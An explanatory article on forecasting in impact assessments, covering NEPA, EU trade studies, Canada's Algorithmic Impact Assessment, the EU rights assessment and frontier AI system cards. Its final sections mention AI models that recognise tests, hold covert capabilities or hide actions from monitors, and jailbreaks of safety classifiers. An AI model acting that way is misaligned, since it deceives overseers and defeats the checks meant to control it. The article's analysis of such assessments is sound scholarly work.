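# Impact assessment before frontier AI is deployed, and how accurate such forecasts prove

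## What an impact assessment forecasts and how a forecast can be checked

An impact assessment is a study of a decision's likely effects, completed before the decision is made. Governments assess roads, dams, regulations and trade agreements in this way. Since the late 2010s, public bodies and companies have begun to assess artificial intelligence systems too, and the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now study a model's likely effects before they release it. Every such study contains forecasts, which can turn out to be wrong.

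*Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, sorts assessments by timing. An ex-ante assessment considers potential impacts before an activity begins, while an ex-post assessment, or evaluation, considers actual impacts once it is under way. The European Commission uses ex-post evaluations of its trade agreements to look for effects not anticipated in the earlier assessment, and for evidence that the agreement caused the changes that followed it.

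That last task is harder than it sounds. Suppose a town is considering a roundabout at a junction that sees 12 crashes a year. Its engineers expect traffic to grow, so they project 14 crashes in the third year if the town does nothing. This projection is the baseline. They project 7 crashes with a roundabout, so they forecast that it will prevent 7. The town builds it, and the junction sees 8 crashes in the third year. But fuel has become expensive, people drive less, and crashes at similar junctions without roundabouts have fallen by a quarter. This suggests that the junction would have seen about 9 crashes without the roundabout. What would have happened without the decision is called the counterfactual, and measured against it the roundabout prevented one crash. The engineers' forecast of the number of crashes was off by only one, but they overestimated the roundabout's effect by a factor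 of seven.

### Where the practice comes from

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States entry *National Environmental Policy Act*, the Act was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach. The government's page *About NEPA* describes the aim as having each federal agency "look before it leaps", which means analysing environmental effects before making a decision.

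The U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to 2025, requires a detailed statement for any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The responsible official must cover five matters: the reasonably foreseeable effects, the unavoidable adverse effects, a range of alternatives, the relationship between short-term uses and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The analysis of alternatives must include the harm that would come from doing nothing, which amounts to a baseline. The list does not include a later comparison of the forecast with the outcome. An agency deciding how deep a review a project needs does not have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable.

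The European Commission applied the idea to trade policy three decades later. It funded *WTO New Round Sustainability Impact Assessment Study* (Kirkpatrick, Lee and Morrissey, 1999), which examined a proposed round of world trade talks. Oxfam's *A Critique of the EC's WTO Sustainability Impact Assessment Study* points out that the researchers had to develop a method and apply it in the same project. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, notes that all the Commission's major trade negotiations since 1999 have had a sustainability impact assessment (SIA), a study of economic, social, environmental and human rights effects. The Commission concluded its negotiations with the South American bloc Mercosur before the SIA was final, too late for negotiators to use the final forecast even if it was accurate. The Ombudsman found that concluding the talks before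 the SIA was final was maladministration.

The Bipartisan Policy Center traces the term "algorithmic impact assessment" to the AI Now Institute, which introduced it in 2018. The institute wanted to help communities judge the claims that vendors and agencies make about automated systems, and decide whether and where such systems are appropriate. Canada's federal government then built a scored questionnaire for its own automated decisions, and in 2020 South Korea became the first country to write AI impact assessments into national legislation.

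### Behaviour, use and consequences

An impact assessment of an AI system may forecast any of three things. The first is how the system will behave, such as how often a chatbot will give a wrong drug dose when a user asks for one. The second is how people will use it, such as how many will ask about doses and how many will act on the answer. The third is the consequence for society, which is what most people mean by impact, such as how many people will be harmed by wrong doses.

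*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. It separates tests of risky system behaviour from the assessment of real-world effects, such as those on labour, misinformation and privacy. Behaviour found in the laboratory leads to social outcomes through the way people use AI, and the paper lists data on that use among the inputs to any forecast of real-world effects.

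A forecast about society depends on forecasts of behaviour and use, and errors in those forecasts can multiply, as a made-up calculation shows. Say the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2 of every 100,000 answers on the subject, users ask 50 million such questions a month, and one wrong answer in 20 leads somebody to take the wrong amount. The forecast is then 1,000 wrong answers and 50 people harmed each month. If each of the three figures is too low by a factor of two, which would be a respectable result for any one of them alone, the true number of people harmed is 400, eight times the forecast. Errors can also cancel, but nobody can count on that.

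How often a model misbehaves depends on what people ask of it, so even a forecast of behaviour contains an assumption about use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate an unreleased model's misbehaviour rate by replaying earlier users' conversations through it. This rate is the share of the model's responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as undesired. They caution that their estimates hold for the mix of conversations they sampled. If a more capable model leads people to use it for new kinds of work, the mix changes and the forecast may no longer apply.

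### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer forecasts that a new model will misbehave in a certain way in 2 of every 100,000 responses, and after release the measured rate is 6 per 100,000. The crudest way to score the forecast is to check whether the rate rose or fell from the previous model's rate as the developer expected. If the previous rate was 1 per 100,000, the developer correctly predicted a rise. If it was 4, the developer predicted a fall, but the rate rose.

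Williams and colleagues measure the size of a miss by multiplicative error, which is the larger of two ratios, forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, the forecast was 2 per 100,000 and the outcome was 6, so the error is 3. Subtraction would give a gap of 4 per 100,000, but a forecast of 300 and an outcome of 304 would give the same gap, even though that forecast is much closer in proportion. Multiplicative error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a forecast of 18 would also score 3. Underestimates are worse for safety, because a developer who forecast 2 exposed users to three times as much misbehaviour as expected, while one who forecast 18 was too cautious.

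The ratio is not usable when a count is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case, estimating the rate from K cases among N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that no cases in 100,000 responses counts as about 0.5 per 100,000. Small counts above zero are also unreliable. If the 6 per 100,000 comes from six cases in 100,000 sampled responses, a model with a true rate of 2 per 100,000 would produce six or more cases about one time in 60. If it comes from three cases in 50,000, the same model would produce three or more about one time in 12, so the apparent miss is much weaker evidence against the forecast.

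Williams and colleagues therefore use the negative log-likelihood for their formal tests, which takes the counts into account. For a forecast rate p and K cases observed in N responses, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]. It is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. With six cases in 100,000 responses, a forecast of 6 per 100,000 scores 64.3, a forecast of 2 scores 66.9 and a forecast of 18 scores 69.7.

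A forecast's score means little without another forecast to compare it with. The obvious comparison is a forecast that nothing will change. If the previous model misbehaved at a rate of 4 per 100,000, the no-change forecast has a multiplicative error of 1.5 in this example, smaller than that of the developer's elaborate forecast.

Many forecasts are probabilities of single events, and for these the usual test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which she gave a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen. One event cannot settle the matter, because something with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. It takes a run of forecasts. Calibration is also compatible with knowing very little: someone who gives every day the long-run average chance of rain will be well calibrated and no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. (Williams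 and colleagues use "rate calibration" in another sense, for the closeness of predicted and observed rates, which is what multiplicative error measures.)

None of these scores covers harms the forecaster did not list. Williams and colleagues check for such omissions separately, by searching conversations after release for kinds of misbehaviour they had not named beforehand.

A forecast can be checked only if it is precise enough to be wrong. The sentence "the system may contribute to the spread of misinformation" is consistent with any outcome, and it does not specify how much misinformation would count, among whom, by when, or who would measure it. For OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, by contrast, Williams and colleagues named 20 kinds of misbehaviour, put a number on each, fixed the grading procedure and chose a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. Even a forecast this precise can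 appear accurate when it is wrong, because the same automated grader is used for both the forecast and the measured outcome. If the grader overlooks half the cases both times, the two figures will agree and both will be too low.

### Three obstacles to checking

An accurate forecast can appear wrong if the developer acts on it. Suppose a developer forecasts 50 bad answers per 100,000, retrains the model because of that figure, and then observes 5. The forecast is off by a factor of 10, yet it may have been perfectly accurate for the model before retraining, and it led to the improvement. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already used findings from simulated deployments to choose mitigations and inform decisions about deployment. The remedy is to write the forecast as a conditional ("if we release this version unchanged") and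 to make a new one after each change. Only the forecast for the version actually released can be checked against the outcome.

If a developer withholds a system, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, so the checking procedure of Williams and colleagues begins with the condition that the model is released. When assessors predict serious harm and the developer holds the system back, nobody learns whether they were right. Forecasts of little harm do get tested, because the system is then released. Published track records therefore consist mostly of forecasts that were reassuring enough to let the decision go ahead, and they are a poor guide to how often alarming forecasts are right. The same problem arises with dams that are never built and trade agreements that are never signed.

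Forecasts of a model's effects on society are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without its release. Forecasts of a model's behaviour mostly avoid this problem, because evaluators can count how often a released model misbehaves. But if employment among translators falls after a release, an evaluator still has to estimate how far it would have fallen anyway. The best substitute for observing the counterfactual is a comparison group. Song and colleagues describe "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and without it. No participant can do the same task for the first time both ways, but one group's average can serve as an estimate of how the other group would have done. A whole economy has no such comparison group, so evaluators of large policies have to estimate the counterfactual from models or from other countries, and their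 conclusions are only as reliable as those estimates.

### Diffuse harm, delayed harm and Collingridge's dilemma

Two kinds of harm make these difficulties worse. One is diffuse harm, which is small for each person or case but large in total, so no single case reveals it. If a screening tool lowers the chance of an interview for one group of applicants from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, no rejected applicant can tell, since nine in ten would not have got an interview anyway. Over a million applications from that group, however, the group loses 10,000 interviews. A diffuse harm may be present in every test and show up only when somebody compares large groups, unlike a rare catastrophe, which is hard to catch in a test but plain to everyone once it happens.

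A delayed harm appears, or becomes measurable, long after the decision that caused it. If junior lawyers stop learning to draft because software drafts for them, the shortage of good senior lawyers appears a decade later. By then, other causes will also have affected the supply of senior lawyers, and any original forecast will have been about a product that its maker has long since replaced. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports a concern that impact assessments concentrate on the short term because long-term outcomes are so uncertain. That focus is understandable, but it leaves out effects that may matter most.

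David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the general problem its best-known form in 1980, in a statement that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young and people could still change its course, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know too little early on because young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into economic and social life. Song and colleagues cite a similar problem from the International AI Safety Report, the "evidence dilemma". Early measures against an emerging AI risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while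 waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared.

The dilemma is most severe when an AI assessment forecasts consequences for society, because these are the hardest to learn about early and the hardest to correct. A developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, and can often correct it afterwards if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Habits of use take longer to see and to undo. The consequences for society appear last, when firms have already reorganised their staff around the system and students have chosen their courses accordingly.

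Collingridge proposed answers to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite it tend to neglect them. His answers include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring decisions that can be reversed when they prove mistaken. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions, even where nobody yet understands the technology itself. For forecasts of impact, the similar decisions with the longest record are trade agreements and large building projects.

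## Questionnaires and rights assessments for AI systems

AI systems have no such record yet. Developers assess frontier models mainly by testing them, but a public body that wants to automate part of its work more often fills in a questionnaire. The steps are much the same across questionnaires.

Suppose a government department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit. The software will approve straightforward applications and send doubtful ones to an officer, who may ask for more evidence. The officials first describe the software and its purpose. They identify the people it will affect, including applicants, their carers and the officers whose work will change. Next they list the harms that could follow, such as an eligible applicant waiting months for money, and rate each one for severity and likelihood. They choose mitigations for the worst harms, such as a deadline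 for dealing with referred cases. A senior official approves the assessment, the department publishes it, and the officials review it periodically or when the software changes.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* (ADMSs are algorithmic decision-making systems) add an initial screening step, and their annexes list systems that always need an assessment and systems that need none. The rules also provide for an expert audit.

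Officials do most of the forecasting when they list and rate the harms. A harm that nobody lists gets no rating and no mitigation. Officials also make a forecast when they choose mitigations. If they set a deadline, for example, they are assuming it will shorten the wait.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's scheme is easy to follow in detail because the government publishes the questions, scoring rules and results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before they put an automated decision system into production. It covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgement, and the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the assessment of benefit applications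 as an example. The disability software would therefore need an AIA even though an officer handles the doubtful cases.

As of May 2026, departments using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording. The risk questions cover why officials want to automate, whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain, whether it will keep learning in use, and whether its training data contains biases. Officials also rate the decision's possible effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The mitigation questions cover whom officials have consulted, whether clients can challenge a decision, and whether the system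 logs overrides by officers.

The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score of at most 77. The current score equals the raw impact score, less 15 per cent if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, which in turn determines the department's duties. The duties in this table come from the 2023 version of the directive, which the Secretariat has since revised.

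| Level | Score | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Documentation on design and function | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Documentation, recurring courses, proof of completion | Treasury Board |

Other duties increase with the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) requires peer review from Level II upwards. Under the 2023 text, at least two experts must review a Level IV system unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A Level I system may decide cases without direct human involvement, while at Level IV a human must make the final decision. No score bars a system outright. Carrying out these duties does not lower a system's level, which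 only a new AIA with updated information can change.

### Scoring the disability software

The area maxima below are the official ones. The scores in the last column are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Disability software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
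| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 94 |

A raw score of 94 is 55.6 per cent of 169, which is Level III. Suppose the department's protections earn 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79.2 per cent. This is just below the threshold, so the current score stays at 94 and the deputy head must approve the system. If the department adds a protection worth one point, its mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5 per cent. The department can then deduct 14.1 points, which lowers the current score to 79.9, or 47.3 per cent. The system falls to Level II, and under the 2023 duties it no longer needs the deputy head's approval.

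One small protection cannot plausibly make that much difference to applicants, yet the first 61 mitigation points earned no reduction. The deduction gives a department a reason to reach the threshold, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm the protections prevent.

The Secretariat instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. For a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm. For a risk question it can understate the risk. If the true answers to three risk questions would add four points each, and the officials do not know them, the raw score is 82 instead of 94. The software is then rated Level II, at 48.5 per cent, only because the officials did not know the answers. A few questions, including the one on bias in the training data, offer "unsure" as an answer,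 and officials who choose it must explain why.

The level is also only partly a forecast of harm. Data questions carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact, and cover matters such as the security classification of the input and who collected it. These are reasonable signs of risk, but two systems with the same score may have quite different effects on the people they assess.

### Predictions in the Canadian form

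Some of the answers are checkable forecasts. The department must give its current service targets, its performance against them, and the change it expects from the system. It must also state what would happen if it did not deploy the system, which provides a rough baseline. For the disability software, officials might write that they now decide 60 per cent of applications within 90 days and expect to reach 85 per cent. A year later, anyone with the department's figures could check whether it had reached 85 per cent.

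The forecasts of harm are much vaguer. Officials explain each rating in a text box, but they do not have to estimate the probability of a harm or the number of people it will reach. A forecast of a "moderate" effect on applicants' economic interests would be hard to disprove, whatever the outcome.

The rating for economic interests concerns the effect on individuals, so it could be the same for programmes of very different sizes. This matters most for diffuse harm. Suppose the software wrongly refers 5 per cent of eligible applicants for more evidence, and one in ten of those gives up. In a programme with 200,000 eligible applicants a year, 1,000 people lose a benefit they were entitled to, compared with 10 in a programme with 2,000. A separate question covers the proportion of clients to whom the department will apply the system, but that could be 100 per cent in both programmes. For delayed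 harm, officials state how long an effect could last and whether it is reversible, but they do not have to state when it might begin.

A department completes the AIA twice, at the start of design and again before production. Many questions change tense between the two. For example, officials first state whether they *will* test their data for bias, and later whether they *have* a process for doing so. Comparing the answers is a useful way to check whether officials kept their promises, but the second assessment comes too early to check whether their forecasts were accurate.

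After a system launches, the 2023 directive requires the department to monitor its outcomes, publish information on how effectively it meets the programme's objectives, and review the AIA on a schedule. These duties do not require anyone to compare the outcomes with the original answers. Around the end of 2024, the Secretariat's guidance page for departments, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still listed its advice on reporting effectiveness as "upcoming", more than five years after the directive first took effect.

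The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct the system. This would be an improvement, but officials need a clear statement of what they expected in order to recognise an impact as unexpected.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they deploy a high-risk AI system. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), the duty falls on public bodies, private operators that provide public services, and every deployer of certain kinds of system. A European agency that bought the disability software would probably have to complete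 a FRIA.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and the groups of people likely to be affected. It must then identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account information from the system's provider. Finally, it must describe how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The assessment does not produce a score or assign the system to a level.

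Ferrigno and colleagues consider the clause on specific risks the crucial one and propose a "what-if" analysis to carry it out. Assessors begin with a broad scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, and divide it into narrower ones, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. For each, they consider which legal obligations the system might breach. This assesses the effect on rights only indirectly, so Ferrigno and colleagues argue for also assessing the damage to rights directly. In the disability case, assessors would look for breaches of data protection law and also judge how far the screening weakens applicants' privacy, even where it breaks no specific rule.

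The method should help assessors be thorough, but its results will be hard to score for accuracy. Ferrigno and colleagues acknowledge that fundamental rights are often open to different interpretations. Two assessors could agree on how many applicants the software will refer and why, but disagree about whether it infringes a right, and observing the outcome would not settle their disagreement.

Deployers have separate duties under Article 26 to monitor the system, inform its provider of risks and suspend its use if necessary. These duties could reveal a bad forecast, but they do not involve comparing the FRIA with what happened. There will also be few FRIAs to compare for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

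The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own methodology, HUDERIA, which covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, judge each possible impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and draw up a mitigation plan. Canadian officials, by contrast, do not have to consider likelihood explicitly. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 guides organisations in assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals and society. An assessor following it must predict the system's uses, including ones the developer did not intend, as well as its effects. Both documents are guidance, not law, so neither can oblige an organisation to compare its predictions with the outcome.

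### Software that helps assessors list harms

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the harm. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reviews several tools that help with this before presenting its own. AHA! uses language models to generate examples of how a given deployment could harm different groups of people. Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt a designer is writing for an AI application, and generates a list of uses, stakeholders and harms that the designer can explore and edit. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles and sorts them into categories.

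RiskLens matches a new product with past incidents. A language model, GPT-4o, first classifies the product and each incident on eight features, such as application domain, target users and type of output. The software then gives each incident I a relevance score for the product P:

score(P, I) = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × sim(P, I) + b)

Here each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they do not, sim is the similarity of their descriptions, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The β weights and the constant b come from training. For example, two matching features with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, a text similarity of 0.6 with a weight of 2, and a b of −2 give a total of 0.8 + 0.5 + (2 × 0.6) − 2 = 0.5 and a score of about 0.62. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents and generated scenarios of how something similar could happen with the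 new product.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including logical coherence and contextual relevance. They used 40,000 pairs to train the ranking and the other 10,000 to validate it. They then had a language model compare RiskLens's recommendations with those of a generic baseline. The model chose RiskLens's in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 85.3 per cent for products from the following twenty months. They checked a sample of the judgements for agreement with humans.

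The user study had 21 participants, all familiar with AI. Tang and colleagues examined the participants' diagrams and spoken accounts of how they assessed a product. They found that the participants considered a broader range of risks, used incidents more often to justify their judgements, and worked in a more structured way. The participants also suggested considerations the software had missed, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues added 13 features on this basis, and the preference over the baseline rose to 91.4 per cent.

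These results suggest that RiskLens helps people produce fuller assessments, but they do not show that the assessments are more accurate, because neither the model's preferences nor the participants' accounts depend on whether harm occurred. A direct test of accuracy looks feasible with the same data, which covers products from 2023 onwards and incidents up to June 2026. Researchers could freeze the list of top five incidents for each early product, check whether similar incidents later involved that product, and compare the hit rate with that of five incidents drawn at random.

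Even a good result would leave out most diffuse harms, because an incident database contains only failures and controversies that somebody noticed and reported. If the disability software causes 1,000 people to abandon valid claims, each may look like any other applicant who never sent the extra documents, and the database may have no record of the harm.

### Completed assessments and the charge of form-filling

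Canadian departments complete the AIA questionnaire for their own projects. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the AIA relies on self-assessment, as do governance tools from Dubai and Ghana. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that people wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

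Without such a standard, honest teams can reach different answers. In the disability example, two teams might agree on everything except 10 of the 52 impact points. One team would give the software a raw score of 94, which is Level III, and the other would give it 84, which is Level II. The Secretariat evidently sees consistency as a concern, since it has written a guide to completing the AIA to improve the "consistency and quality of questionnaire responses".

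The stakeholders the Secretariat consulted raised similar points. According to its *WWHR Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review*, they asked for better AIAs that were easier to find, and for an examination of whether the directive's requirements work. The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left the AIA's scoring to later reviews. Such consultations record opinions. A study would need to give several teams the same system to measure how far their scores diverge.

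Peer review could catch careless answers, but the peer review requirement in the 2023 directive has experts review the system and does not mention the AIA. The 2024 proposals would also have them review the AIA and its supporting documents. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-handling system records a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 under an earlier version of the tool. That put the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to clients. If the department had underestimated the risks, the resulting low score would have removed the requirement for anyone else to check.

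Critics can fairly object that much of this is form-filling. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, with around 80 questions, gives a completion time of "at least 35 minutes". Gathering the information would take longer, but an official under pressure could finish the form without learning anything new about the system. The impact level it assigns still changes what the department must do next, so the AIA has some influence even when the official is not paying much attention. The scores cannot show whether it often leads a department to redesign or abandon a system.

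Defenders of the form can reply that it creates a public record and identifies a responsible official. Every AIA names the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and the department must publish the results. The OECD reports that the Canadian government has already used AIAs, among other sources, to compile its first register of federal AI systems.

Outsiders can also test a record. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit in which external researchers interview the people behind an AI project after deployment about how they expected the project to achieve its aims and what social, environmental and economic effects it had. Züger and colleagues developed the audit partly because few people check whether projects that promise "AI for good" do any good. An auditor who reached the disability software two years after launch could check the 85 per cent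 forecast in the published AIA against the department's figures. The same AIA would give the auditor only the word "moderate" for the applicants who gave up, and the name of the official to ask about it.

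## What frontier developers assess before a release

The developer of a frontier model can test it before anyone outside the company uses it. The developer first describes a threat model, an account of who could cause serious harm with the model and how. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. It tests whether the model reaches the threshold, adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to release the model and to whom. Developers publish much of this reasoning in a system card, the document that reports their tests and safeguards for a model at release.

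### One system card, step by step

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses the model to make and deploy a known weapon. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can give such a person significant help. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon, using the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The threshold here is that the model can functionally replace the specialist.

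The tests for CB-1 included two long virology tasks that required the model to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. It met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, and even "low concern" requires meeting them for all 10. Anthropic has little confidence in this test because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not. For several of the tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would make the model appear less capable than it is.

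Human experts also tried to plan attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 may cross the CB-1 threshold and treated it as though it had. The safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who report ways to bypass the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judged the remaining risk low but not negligible, and released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

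The statements in this chain differ in kind, and in how anyone could show them to be false. (A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards.)

| Statement | Kind | What could show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks | Measurement | Repeating the tests |
| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity cyber jailbreak | Measurement | Records of the testing; a later jailbreak would show only that the search missed one |
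| The model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon | Forecast about use | A controlled trial in which such people do no better with the model |
| The model cannot replace a world-leading specialist | Forecast about use | A team without a specialist doing a specialist's work with the model |
| With the safeguards, catastrophic chemical and biological risk is low | Forecast about society | Attacks by people who used the model; otherwise very little |

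The decision to release depends most on the claim that the remaining risk is low, which is also the hardest claim to check. Ten years without an attack would be consistent with low risk, but also with moderate risk and some luck.

### Where judgement enters

The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

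Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These findings are compatible, since a good plan for protecting a crop is far from being a working weapon. But there is no formula for combining them, and Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about the result. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but all five teams had it, so nobody observed an attempt without it.

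Anthropic has also moved the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the policy's threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people develop new weapons. A 2026 revision narrowed this to whether a model could replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but "no model has crossed CB-2" is a weaker claim after the revision, so anyone compiling a track record would have to score the two versions separately.

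Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) bases much of its reasoning on comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological and chemical tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore reached the same conclusion and applied the same expanded biological safeguards.

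Comparing a new model with the previous one is a sensible way to assess a small change, but small changes add up. If each of five successive models is 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, every comparison shows a modest difference, even though the fifth model is 61 per cent more dangerous than the starting point. Anthropic's risk reports partly protect against this because they assess all the company's models together.

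A test also stops being informative when models score near the top of it. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that this has happened to Anthropic's autonomy tests, and that the company now relies on impressions. Anthropic also assesses whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research progress, and reports no such doubling for Opus 5.5. This measure also depends on a counterfactual, since the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI.

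### Risk reports and the word "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Because the claims are separate, a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole report. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

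The overall conclusion is still a verbal rating. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, then its most capable general-access model, as "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic rated its newest model's risk as "low", explaining that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

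It is welcome that a developer corrected a published assessment in response to events, but observers still cannot check either rating. Suppose "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and "low" means 1 in 1,000. A year without a catastrophe is at least 99.9 per cent likely under both ratings, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other. Observers can learn more by checking the claims behind the ratings. If a model hid a serious action from Anthropic's monitors for a month, that would be strong evidence against the claim about covert capabilities, even if the action did no damage.

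Anthropic has promised in its own policy to publish a risk report every three to six months and include reviews of past decisions, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. These reviews could become the ex-post evaluations that the Canadian directive does not require. However, Mowshowitz warns that the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

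### Outside evaluators

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also brings in outside organisations, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

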